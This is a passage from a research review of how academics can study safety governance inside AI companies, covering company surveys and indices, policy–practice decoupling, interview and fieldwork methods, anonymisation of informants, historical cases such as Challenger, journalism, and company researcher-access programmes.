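In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed the nine companies a questionnaire to gather information beyond their published documents. Sixteen of its 35 questions were about whistleblowing policies, and others covered outside testing, safety teams and the internal use of models. Five companies replied. Five of eight companies had replied for the previous edition, as Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. xAI had answered before but did not in 2026.

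The four companies that didn't reply also have the four lowest scores, though Alibaba Cloud is only a hundredth of a point behind Z.ai. Companies with weak practices may prefer not to answer, or the experts may have had less evidence to give them credit for. The index doesn't show which explanation is right, and the institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

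Companies' survey answers sometimes add information. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies, but the reviewers could give them some credit for details they shared in the survey or for published material on related measures, such as an anonymous hotline. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after the model had been in broad internal use for a period. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use, the stage of deployment outsiders know least about. But the institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful.

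Saeri and colleagues found contact details for 178 of the 200 companies in their sample and invited each to check the list of documents attributed to it, add missing ones and correct errors. Of these emails, 173 arrived, and 16 companies responded, or about 9%. The companies that didn't reply have not confirmed that their records are complete. The researchers had taken the addresses from company documents and web searches, so many of the emails may not have reached anyone responsible for AI.

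By contrast, seven of the 13 companies scored in the transparency index in 2025 wrote whole reports for it. Those companies knew they would be named in a well-known ranking, and they probably had staff whose job was to answer. Companies' willingness to respond seems to depend at least as much on publicity as on how much work the researchers ask for.

### Risks that the largest companies don't mention

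Most document studies cover a dozen or so AI developers. Saeri and colleagues instead studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked which of 24 risks from AI each company acknowledged. A company acknowledged a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe any response.

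Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the same is true of 62% of the largest 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The companies that acknowledged risks mentioned discrimination most often, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, and loss of privacy. Among the 100 largest, only four mentioned dangerous capabilities, and none mentioned competitive pressure to release unsafe systems or the concentration of power among those who control AI. The 272 experts in a companion survey judged these three risks to be among the five most severe. Across all the risks, the experts' severity ratings had no clear relation to how many companies acknowledged each risk.

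Companies in sectors that the experts considered more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it, by about 7 percentage points for each step on a five-point scale. The experts' views on who was responsible for dealing with a risk made no apparent difference. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values.

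That last comparison is weaker evidence about frontier AI companies than it seems. The sample contains only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It includes Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, but Saeri and colleagues excluded system cards and other documents about individual models, where a developer would report tests for dangerous or misaligned behaviour. The figure of two out of 13 may therefore be too low. The study is much better evidence about the banks, retailers and manufacturers that use AI.

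Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample fund the research group that carried it out. The team says none of these funders influenced the results. It has published its data and code, so others can check how it coded the documents.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a measure of what companies do, because a company may manage a risk without disclosing it or disclose a risk without managing it. They also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported taking some action to reduce risks from AI, but the descriptions were so vague that the team had to abandon its plan to match each action to the risk it was supposed to address.

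### Decoupling and silence

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how decoupling, the gap between formal rules and daily work, can last for years. An organisation depends on the approval of governments, funders and the public, so it adopts the offices and procedures they expect in order to look legitimate. The people who do the work face other pressures, and if an official procedure gets in their way, they carry on as before. Managers have little reason to inspect the work closely, because an inspection might expose the gap. None of this requires dishonesty, since the staff who wrote a policy may believe in it even if the team that launches the product has never read it.

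Conditions at AI companies favor decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. Outsiders expect a safety policy and can see whether one exists, but they mostly can't see whether anyone follows it. Researchers can't tell from the policies alone whether decoupling is common in these companies, because a company that follows its rules and one that ignores them may publish the same text.

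The best evidence in these studies comes from comparing companies' policies with their conduct. The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' whistleblowing policies separately from their records, drawing on press reports and known incidents. Its reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The mismatch was clearest at Meta, which had a policy of reasonable quality but had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against someone. The evidence is thin because it consists of a few incidents, some of them only alleged. A company with no reported incidents might treat its whistleblowers well, or its employees might be too frightened to speak. Still, the comparison gives some evidence of whether companies follow their policies, which a score based on the policy alone cannot provide.

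Judging companies by their published documents can also underrate those that disclose little. When researchers asked companies for information for the 2024 transparency index, the companies supplied plenty that they had never published. Some of it was favourable or harmless, such as the fact that a developer had not used human labour to create its training data. A disclosure score, whether high or low, can therefore misrepresent a company's practices.

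The two errors don't cancel out, and they could put companies in the wrong order in a ranking. A large company with a policy department will tend to look better than it is, while a smaller one with careful engineers but nobody to document their work will tend to look worse. Pressure for more disclosure reduces the error from silence but may increase the error from decoupling, because companies learn which statements raise their scores. This applies to legal duties to publish safety policies as well as to voluntary indices.

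Evidence from climate reporting suggests that disclosure rules can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the United Kingdom required them to report those emissions. A duty to report on the quality of a committee's discussion would probably have less effect, because outsiders can't check it in the way they can roughly check emissions against fuel and electricity use.

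### Deliberate control of information

Decoupling can be unplanned, but companies may also manage evidence deliberately. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, point out that AI companies often control how information about risk is produced and shared, and may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort it. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four types of practice, though the evidence that AI companies engage in them is uneven.

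**Information generation** means influencing what research is done and how. A precedent in medicine is drug manufacturers paying for trials of their own drugs. The Future of Life Institute found in its index that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed. These are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm, and a company that doesn't run one has no bad result to disclose. However, such trials are slow and expensive, and nothing in the index shows that any company avoided them because it feared a bad result.

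**Information visibility** is about who can see the evidence, inside and outside the company. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont settled claims by the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had failed to report what it knew about the risks of PFOA, a substance used in making non-stick coatings. *INDRA* (2026), which presents a tool for searching industry archives, describes seminars on "caution in writing" that the tobacco industry's lawyers organised. Such advice could keep the most important information out of a company's files, so even a researcher with full access to them would miss it.

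The case against AI companies is strongest in studies of their published documents. The transparency index shows that companies withhold a great deal of information, though security and competition can justify some of this. Agreements that stop people from criticising a company are harder to defend on those grounds, so Meta's enforcement of one is stronger evidence than a low transparency score.

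Perceived credibility concerns how others interpret the evidence and whether they trust it. The tobacco industry's trade association ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge", whose dean evidently did not expect outsiders to learn what people said there. For AI companies, the most direct evidence is a 2020 Reuters report, cited by Abdalla and Abdalla, that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. That report is several years old and concerns research papers at one company. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer payment to some of their outside testers, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that any tester softened a finding.

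**Information acknowledgement** means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. The documents that Saeri and colleagues coded omit whole categories of risk, which could reflect avoidance but could also reflect ignorance or indifference. To show avoidance, a researcher would need evidence that a company knew of a risk it didn't mention. Historians can show this for tobacco companies because they have the companies' internal papers. The charge also seems less plausible for the leading AI developers, because several of them warn publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. It is more plausible for Mistral, because the institute's reviewers found that its leaders consistently played down such risks and sometimes dismissed them, though the leaders may believe what they say.

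Ezell and Bucknall set out seven kinds of policy response, including whistleblower protection, outside risk assessment and limits on confidentiality. Another is to expand legal privileges, which can shield some internal communications from use in court. If staff knew that a candid memo could not be used against the company, they might investigate a danger more thoroughly and record what they found, but the same protection could permanently keep the memo from academics.

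## Interviews, staff surveys and fieldwork

Employees know things about governance that their companies seldom write down, such as whose opinion settles an argument and what happened to the last person who objected to a launch. Under OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's leaders accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, conclude from public sources that senior people across the industry, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make such decisions. An employee could add how often the leaders have rejected a recommendation, how long the advisory group had to read the test results, and whether staff avoid sending the group bad news.

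Researchers also have to check what people tell them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch, and credited the company's good management. Yet academics had publicly criticised the company, including his part of it, several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Watching people at work helps, because an observer can notice things nobody would think to mention in an interview, such as junior staff falling silent when a vice president joins the call.

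Interviews with 25 people can show that something happens, but measuring how often it happens requires a survey. A researcher could ask everyone in a safety team whether they had kept quiet about a concern in the past year, or whether they believed they could halt a launch. The second question is close to the idea of safety culture in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI. The paper uses the term for conditions in which a junior operator or pilot can override a senior one when safety requires it. Companies survey their own staff, for example on how much AI speeds up their work, and METR has criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys. To run an independent survey on governance, an outsider would need the company's staff list, or at least its permission to circulate the questions.

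### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Most of the interview research is about "responsible AI" staff, who work on fairness, transparency, privacy and similar matters at technology companies. The three studies described here use evidence from before frontier AI companies began publishing safety policies in 2023, so they are best treated as historical evidence.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Two were outspoken employees without supervisory duties, and the rest had some formal responsibility for ethics. The researchers also drew on fieldwork, including meetings and workshops where such staff shared their experiences. They found that companies were building ethics work around three beliefs they already held: that talented engineers can handle any problem,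 that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. One person said an internal negotiation over whether to accept a client's project was about "mechanics and politics" and never really about ethics. In a companion report, *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf add that the industry is good at solutions that work at scale, while ethical harms depend on particular circumstances.

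Metcalf and colleagues also point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. If a committee stops a dangerous release, outsiders may learn of the decision only from interviews.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) had easier access for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* because most of them worked in industry. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, whom they found through recommendations from earlier participants. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted in response to bad press or legal pressure. Some staff made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Rakova and colleagues later presented early results at a workshop, which led them to recommend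 that people at several levels of an organisation should be able to veto a decision. That suggests few could at the time, though the people at the workshop had chosen to attend because the subject interested them.

Ali and colleagues give the fullest account of what happens to objections. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Product managers controlled the time and money that ethics staff needed, and executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after training the model, when a serious objection would delay the launch. Objections also competed with targets for revenue or user numbers, and one intern had never seen anyone produce evidence strong enough to outweigh those targets.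 His team had three bosses during his three-month internship, so he couldn't find out what his predecessors had already tried.

Ethics staff lacked authority, so they relied on persuasion. One tried to find out who on a product team had the most influence, then made sure the right people attended when he presented his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. An organisation chart would not show any of this. Because staff relied on persuasion, the outcome depended on who happened to be involved, and the person who objected took the risk. One man left his job because he expected to be the one who would have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if he did.

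Ali and colleagues interpret these findings as decoupling, including a form that Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described in 2012, in which a company follows its own rule but doesn't get the intended result. For example, a company might always hold a review, but too late to change the product. An auditor who checked only whether the reviews took place would miss this problem.

The three studies' findings on deadlines and incentives agree, but most of the interviewees were people whose job is to raise objections, and such people tend to think their colleagues should listen more. Only four of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. As a small check, the team contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

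Conditions have probably changed since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Those from 2023 onwards describe more dedicated roles, committees, mandatory checklists and internal audits. One study interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, from throughout the period, report that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other development work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and most of the evidence of progress comes from employees describing their own workplaces. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it.

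### The search for studies of frontier AI companies

Research of this kind on frontier AI companies is very scarce. Five searches of arXiv, an online repository where AI researchers post papers, looked for interviews, surveys and ethnographies from 2025 and 2026. They found only one study with staff from named frontier companies. The searches did not cover other databases, books or the press, so there may be more.

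Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies and four had left them. The interviews covered whether AI will take over AI research, what the dangers are and how to reduce them. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Staff at the companies said they regularly discussed the risks of automating AI research with colleagues, and one was impressed by how openly the leaders raised the subject.

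That is useful evidence about what people in these companies feel free to discuss. But none of the published questions is about who approves the internal use of a model, or whether anyone has tried to stop it. The list of participants doesn't show how many of the seven current employees worked at each company, so a reader can't tell whether the open discussion was typical of the industry or of one employer. Two earlier interview studies that Field and colleagues cite were even smaller, with eight and five researchers, and dealt mainly with bottlenecks and forecasts.

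Ethnographers have studied the community around AI companies without doing fieldwork inside them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the wider AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close personal networks and a shared vocabulary gave a fairly small group influence over policy. Such networks may well affect decisions inside companies too, but researchers cannot observe this from public forums.

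### From the first email to publication

Suppose an academic wants to interview the safety team in the constructed case, where a product team loosened a filter two months after launch. She can ask the company for permission or write to the staff directly. If she asks the company, a gatekeeper, probably in the communications or legal department, decides whether the project goes ahead and may choose whom she meets. The gatekeeper can offer her satisfied managers and leave out the engineers who disputed the test.

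Insiders can sometimes avoid this problem. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) examines a company whose AI governance officer was the paper's first author. The officer observed preparatory conversations with the company's leaders that an outsider would rarely see. The paper acknowledges that the officer had also designed the workshop under study and had a professional interest in its success. A second author with no tie to the company challenged the officer's interpretations in weekly meetings, though they concede that this reduced the risk of bias without removing it.

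Most staff whom an academic contacts directly will probably refuse or not reply. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers about intellectual property, or worries about privacy. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, an acceptance rate of 14%. Neither study could establish how the people who refused differed from those who agreed, which matters because staff who have just seen a launch go badly have more to report and also risk more by talking.

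Employees have reason to fear for their jobs. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed people's careers in 43% to 57% of the cases it examined. Most research interviews are much less dangerous, because the employee describes ordinary work and accuses no one, but the employee can't know which remark will annoy a manager. Four of the people who spoke to Ali and colleagues refused to be recorded, and Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews. Without recordings, they had to rely on written notes, which participants in several cases asked to check before the team used them.

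Letting interviewees check their own words protects them and can correct mistakes. A company that reviews the draft can reasonably ask to remove a security detail or a customer's name, but a general right of approval would also let it remove the findings. A safer contract would list what the company may delete, set a deadline for its review, and allow the researcher to report that a deletion took place. A researcher who recruits staff privately avoids company review, but cannot easily show the company her evidence and ask for its response without revealing who talked.

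The academic's university also has to approve the project. The University of Bath gave ethics approval to *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study of responsible AI in a small professional field, before the interviews began. Participants learned how the researchers would use their data and that they could withdraw. Such rules exist to protect the people interviewed, but they can slow a project down, and a cautious committee may ask for the employer's written permission, which would again let the employer block the interviews. The rules can also make the results harder to check. Field and colleagues promised to delete even the anonymised transcripts when the research was complete, so that a leak or court order could no longer expose them, but this also meant other researchers could not reread them.

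Former employees are easier to recruit because they no longer have a manager to worry about, though a confidentiality agreement may still bind them. They made up four of the 11 people with frontier-company experience in the study by Field and colleagues. Someone who left after losing an argument about safety may remember it in detail, but can't reliably say how often such arguments end that way. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, so a person who resigned before the company set up its release committee can't describe how that committee works. Approved interviews are likely to favour contented staff, and private interviews discontented staff, so a researcher needs both and should report the results separately.

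### How three details can identify one person

Removing a name often does little to hide a speaker. Suppose the academic gets her interviews, and the safety team in the constructed case has 60 members. She quotes "a research engineer with more than four years at the company, who argued that the attack tasks were too easy". A colleague who reads the paper can use the speaker's job, tenure and opinion to narrow down who it was.

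| Detail | Staff who fit this detail | Staff who fit this and every earlier detail |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the safety team | 60 | 60 |
| Research engineer | 24 | 24 |
| More than four years at the company | 10 | 4 |
| Argued that the tasks were too easy | 5 | 1 |

Each of the last three details fits at least five people, but together they fit only one. Outsiders couldn't identify the speaker from them, because they don't know who joined when or who said what. Her manager, the person she most needs to hide her identity from, knows both.

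The academic could leave out the length of service. If four of the five people who objected were research engineers, the quotation would fit four people. Leaving out the job title too would raise the number only to five, because everyone who followed the dispute remembers who objected. If two of the five are women, using "she" would narrow the candidates to two. If the manager guesses wrong, someone who never spoke to the academic may suffer for it.

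To protect the speaker properly, the academic has to describe the event more vaguely, because the details that make the quotation good evidence also identify the speaker. "A member of the safety team had raised concerns about a test before a launch" might fit 30 of the 60, but readers could no longer connect the objection with this test or judge whether the speaker was well placed to know.

Published studies differ in how they conceal participants' identities. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* describes employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms and gives participants letter codes. Field and colleagues put a participant number beside each quotation. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on a few talkative people, but they can also collect everything one participant said, and each remark may add a clue to that person's identity. An appendix gives one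 PhD student's university, which the main list of participants leaves out, though the student may have agreed to this.

Hiding an interviewee's employer also works less well for frontier AI companies. A participant in the study by Rakova and colleagues could have worked at any of 19 organisations. Field and colleagues define frontier companies as only five firms, and a reader who knows the industry could probably guess the firm from a description of its release process. Combining interviews from several companies, waiting a year before publishing, or asking each interviewee which details to drop would each help, but a delay makes the findings less useful to anyone who wants to change how the company works now.

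### Aircraft carriers and the Challenger launch

Researchers have gained much better access to other organisations that do dangerous work than to AI companies. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. Its members went to sea on US Navy aircraft carriers and studied air traffic control and an electricity company. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck had the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, and would not be punished for being wrong. Research on frontier AI companies has yet to produce a comparable account of who can stop a release and what happens to them afterwards.

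The Berkeley work was probably possible partly because the Navy and the air traffic controllers had no commercial rivals who could profit from a published description of their routines. It probably also helped that the group asked how these organisations managed to do so well, a question a commander can welcome more easily than an inquiry into failures. A frontier AI company could agree to something similar, such as letting researchers follow a launch from the first test to the final approval. But researchers who depend on a friendly host may see the organisation only at its best. Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, went through records of American nuclear weapons operations and found a history of near accidents that the weapons' good safety record had obscured.

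Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, obtained her evidence in almost the opposite way. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart following its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, a presidential commission collected documents and testimony from NASA and its contractors. The National Archives made much of this material available. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan studied these records and conducted her own interviews. She didn't need NASA to grant her access because the public inquiry had already forced it to disclose the records.

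Vaughan found that engineers and managers had largely followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find managers knowingly breaking them to keep to the schedule. When the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets showed unexpected damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each successful flight made the next decision easier. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The constructed case could develop in the same way. The committee approved a model that completed one attack task in ten, and it might accept two in ten at the next launch because nothing bad had happened after the first. Every approval would comply with the company's procedures, and only someone who could follow the reasoning from one launch to the next would see the standard slipping.

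Metcalf and colleagues argued in 2019 that technology companies were worse placed than NASA to avoid this, because NASA at least had a clear list of intolerable losses, such as loss of life. That contrast is weaker now that frontier AI companies have written thresholds for severe risks into their safety policies. Vaughan gained her access only after seven people had died, and her book appeared ten years after the launch. An AI company could replace most of its models and much of its staff several times in ten years.

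### What journalists add

The most detailed accounts of decisions inside a frontier AI company have come from journalists. Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives for *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of the company. That is about eight times as many people as Field and colleagues reached across all the frontier companies. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, reports that in 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that only one had been approved.

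No academic interview study has reported anything so specific about a frontier company. Journalists can report such detail partly because they work under different rules. They don't need a university's approval, and they name the company, the date and often the people involved. A careful reporter looks for a second source or a document to confirm an allegation, and asks the company to respond before publication. Named people can then dispute the account, which gives readers a check that an anonymised study lacks.

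Academics usually report how they recruited people and how many they interviewed, and they ask everyone much the same questions. Journalists rarely publish their questions or say how many people declined to talk, and they choose episodes for their importance or drama. If her sources are right, Hagey's account is good evidence that the approval process failed at least once. It can't show how many other releases went through properly, because people have little reason to tell a reporter about those.

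## Company programmes for academic researchers

Several AI companies run programmes for outside researchers, so an academic can apply openly instead of persuading employees to talk one at a time. Most suit people who study models and offer much less to the academic in the constructed case, who wants to know why a committee approved a release and why a product team later loosened the filter.

### Credits and model access

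The most common benefit is free use of a model. Companies sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's own software send prompts and collect the answers. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), successful applicants receive $1,000 in API credits, or more in rare cases, for work on AI safety and alignment that the company considers a high priority. The credits cover only publicly available models. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and it does not notify unsuccessful applicants or explain its rejections.

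OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets a maximum of $1,000 in credits per application. Researchers at universities and other research organisations can apply, as can nonprofits that do research. Eligible subjects include the effects of AI on society. The credits expire after 12 months. A researcher who moves to another university can't transfer them and has to apply again.

If each exchange with a model costs two cents, $1,000 buys 50,000 exchanges. That is enough to run 500 prompts ten times each under ten different settings, and a graduate student could use the results to write a good paper about a filter.

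Other offers support research that uses AI to study something else. Anthropic (2026) gives separate credits for scientific projects, with a focus on biology, and Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) offers eligible research groups free standard accounts. Unusually, the official rules for the science credits say that recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and that Anthropic may keep and analyse the transcripts and publish anonymised, aggregated findings. Anthropic therefore already has a routine for interviews with academics, in which it asks the questions.

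Deeper model access is scarcer. Anthropic offers its non-public models only through a very small number of testing partnerships, which are separate from the credit programme. *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, records that Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) had published the weights of their most capable models, so researchers did not need to apply for access. It also records that Anthropic had given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The table lists this as model access, so it is not evidence that he could read committee papers.

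### Grants, consortia and government schemes

Money is more flexible than credits because it can pay for interviews, travel or a research assistant. NextGenAI is the largest university consortium described here. In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), OpenAI committed $50 million in grants, computing and API access to 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and the Boston Public Library. That averages about $3.3 million each, though OpenAI did not announce the shares or any terms governing publication. Its examples are nearly all uses of AI, such as diagnosing rare diseases faster and transcribing old texts in Oxford's Bodleian Library.

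The arrangement at one member, the University of Michigan, looks more open. According to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*, it can buy computing power from any provider, and OpenAI also contributes research grants for faculty. A professor there said the university's AI research includes the implications for society. Such a grant might pay for a study of OpenAI's governance, but the researcher would still have to ask OpenAI for interviews.

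In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from these companies and from philanthropists. The fund's main purpose was to help independent researchers test advanced models, so it too was designed for technical work.

Government schemes can give academics clearer rights to publish. The UK AI Security Institute invites academics to work with its staff on projects that usually last four to six months. It promises in *Academic Engagement* to make the results public as joint papers, open code, datasets or competitions. Applicants send a CV, a publication list and a 500-word proposal, and the institute decides case by case whether to add funding or computing resources. The projects are on technical subjects, including safeguards and "safety cases", which are structured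 arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a larger grant scheme with an initial £15 million for research on alignment and keeping AI systems under control. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so a government scheme can still depend partly on company support. AISI's commitment to publish covers work done with the institute but does not extend to access to a company's records.

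### Fellowships, joint laboratories and dual appointments

A fellowship pays a researcher to work on a project for several months with a mentor from the company. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. The company welcomes social scientists and lists ethics among its priorities, which might attract someone who studies governance. But fellows "will not have internal system access" and work remotely or in a shared office in Berkeley.

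Anthropic's fellowship is far more generous than its credits. It pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $127,000 per person over four months. Fellows mainly use public APIs and models that anyone can download. Anthropic expects fellows to produce a public output, and over 80% of those in an earlier cohort produced papers.

Established academics would find the programme hard to join because it is full-time and Anthropic (2026) requires fellows to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada without its help in getting a visa. The programme suits newcomers better. The careers service at USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, told students that the cohort expected to start in January 2027 required strong programming skills but no doctorate or published papers. Between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received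 a full-time job offer from Anthropic, which gives fellows who hope for one a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

The track closest to governance is economics and policy. Its possible projects include finding early signs that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and its economic research uses data from outside the company. Anthropic looks for applicants "able to take direction and contribute to team priorities", which would rule out an academic who wants to study her own question about how the company approves releases.

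These fellows work with the Anthropic Institute, a group inside the company that studies AI's effects on the world. Anthropic (2026) says the institute will use information available only inside a frontier company and publish what it learns. One of the 35 topics on its agenda is a "fire drill" to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions if AI research suddenly accelerated. Another is how people can keep control of AI systems that develop their own successors. None of the topics is how Anthropic decides to release a model. The institute could produce evidence that no outsider could collect, but company employees choose the questions and decide what to publish.

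Microsoft also runs a fellowship through its AI Economy Institute, whose stated mission is to understand the adoption of AI across economies, industries and communities. The fellowship is less closely related to company governance than Microsoft's title, *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*, suggests.

Joint laboratories and dual appointments bring academics and company staff closer together. At the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which IBM founded in 2017 with a ten-year, $240 million commitment, university and company scientists work on the same technical projects. A person with a dual appointment works for a university and a company at the same time, as Yann LeCun did for many years as a professor at New York University and a senior AI scientist at Meta. Such a person may attend internal meetings and know the people who make decisions, but has an employee's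 duty of confidentiality.

An academic can also join a company's board. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became a director of OpenAI in 2024 and chaired the committee that oversees its safety and security decisions. He could see far more of OpenAI's governance than any fellow. But a director's duty is to oversee the company, and he can't use its board papers in a journal article.

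| Arrangement | What the researcher receives | Who can take part | Organisational access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic credits | $1,000 for public models | Safety and alignment researchers in supported countries | None |
| OpenAI credits | Up to $1,000 for public models | Researchers at universities, other research organisations and nonprofits | None |
| NextGenAI | Grants, computing and API access from a $50 million commitment | 15 founding institutions | None announced |
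| AI Safety Fund | Grants | Independent researchers | None announced |
| AISI collaborations | Joint work with the institute, sometimes with funding | Academics in technical AI safety | None at companies |
| Alignment Project | Grants | Researchers in technical AI safety | None at companies |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing and mentors | Individuals from a range of fields | Mentors, but no internal systems |
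| Anthropic fellowship | $3,850 a week, computing and mentors | People with the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | Mentors |
| Dual appointment | A company job alongside a university post | People the company chooses | Yes, under an employee's duty of confidentiality |

None of the programmes that take applications promises access to decision records, interviews about governance or permission to attend meetings. Mentoring comes closest, because a fellow who talks to a company researcher every week may learn a lot about how that team works, but the fellowship does not give her permission to use those conversations as evidence. Private arrangements may exist, since a company would have little reason to advertise that it had let a professor study its release committee in confidence.

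### What Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024

Researchers were already complaining about access when Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. They compared the companies' published policies and interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, then updated the policy comparison in August. They excluded Meta because anyone could download its Llama 2 model. The Mozilla Foundation supported the work.

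The report does not give the number of interviews, so its account of researchers' experiences is harder to assess than its comparison of policies. The comparison is also inconsistent. The main text says that Anthropic and Cohere had bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), but an annex says that Cohere had none and that Anthropic offered no financial rewards.

Harrington and Vermeulen mainly concluded that companies acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that matched their priorities or threatened them less. Inflection and Anthropic, for instance, brought in biosecurity experts to test models before release because the companies already considered biology a high risk. That was sensible, but experts chosen this way are unlikely to find a danger the company has not thought of.

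In the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a government programme, researchers in the United States applied to the National Science Foundation for computing and model access donated by companies. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits, and OpenAI gave up to $1.25 million in model credits, including $1 million for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic supported ten researchers on climate projects and excluded research on its own Claude models, so a donor could still restrict the use of its donation even though a public body handled the applications.

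In 2024, as now, Anthropic offered $1,000, reviewed applications monthly and gave researchers no exemption from its usage policy. OpenAI's process appears to have slowed. Harrington and Vermeulen reported a wait of four to six weeks, but OpenAI now reviews applications quarterly and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits.

Researchers' access to models and data has improved in some ways. Anthropic now considers requests to use certain retired models at the normal price, which can help researchers repeat old experiments. In 2024 no developer in the study shared information about how people used its products, but Anthropic has since published such data in its Economic Index and promised more detailed figures.

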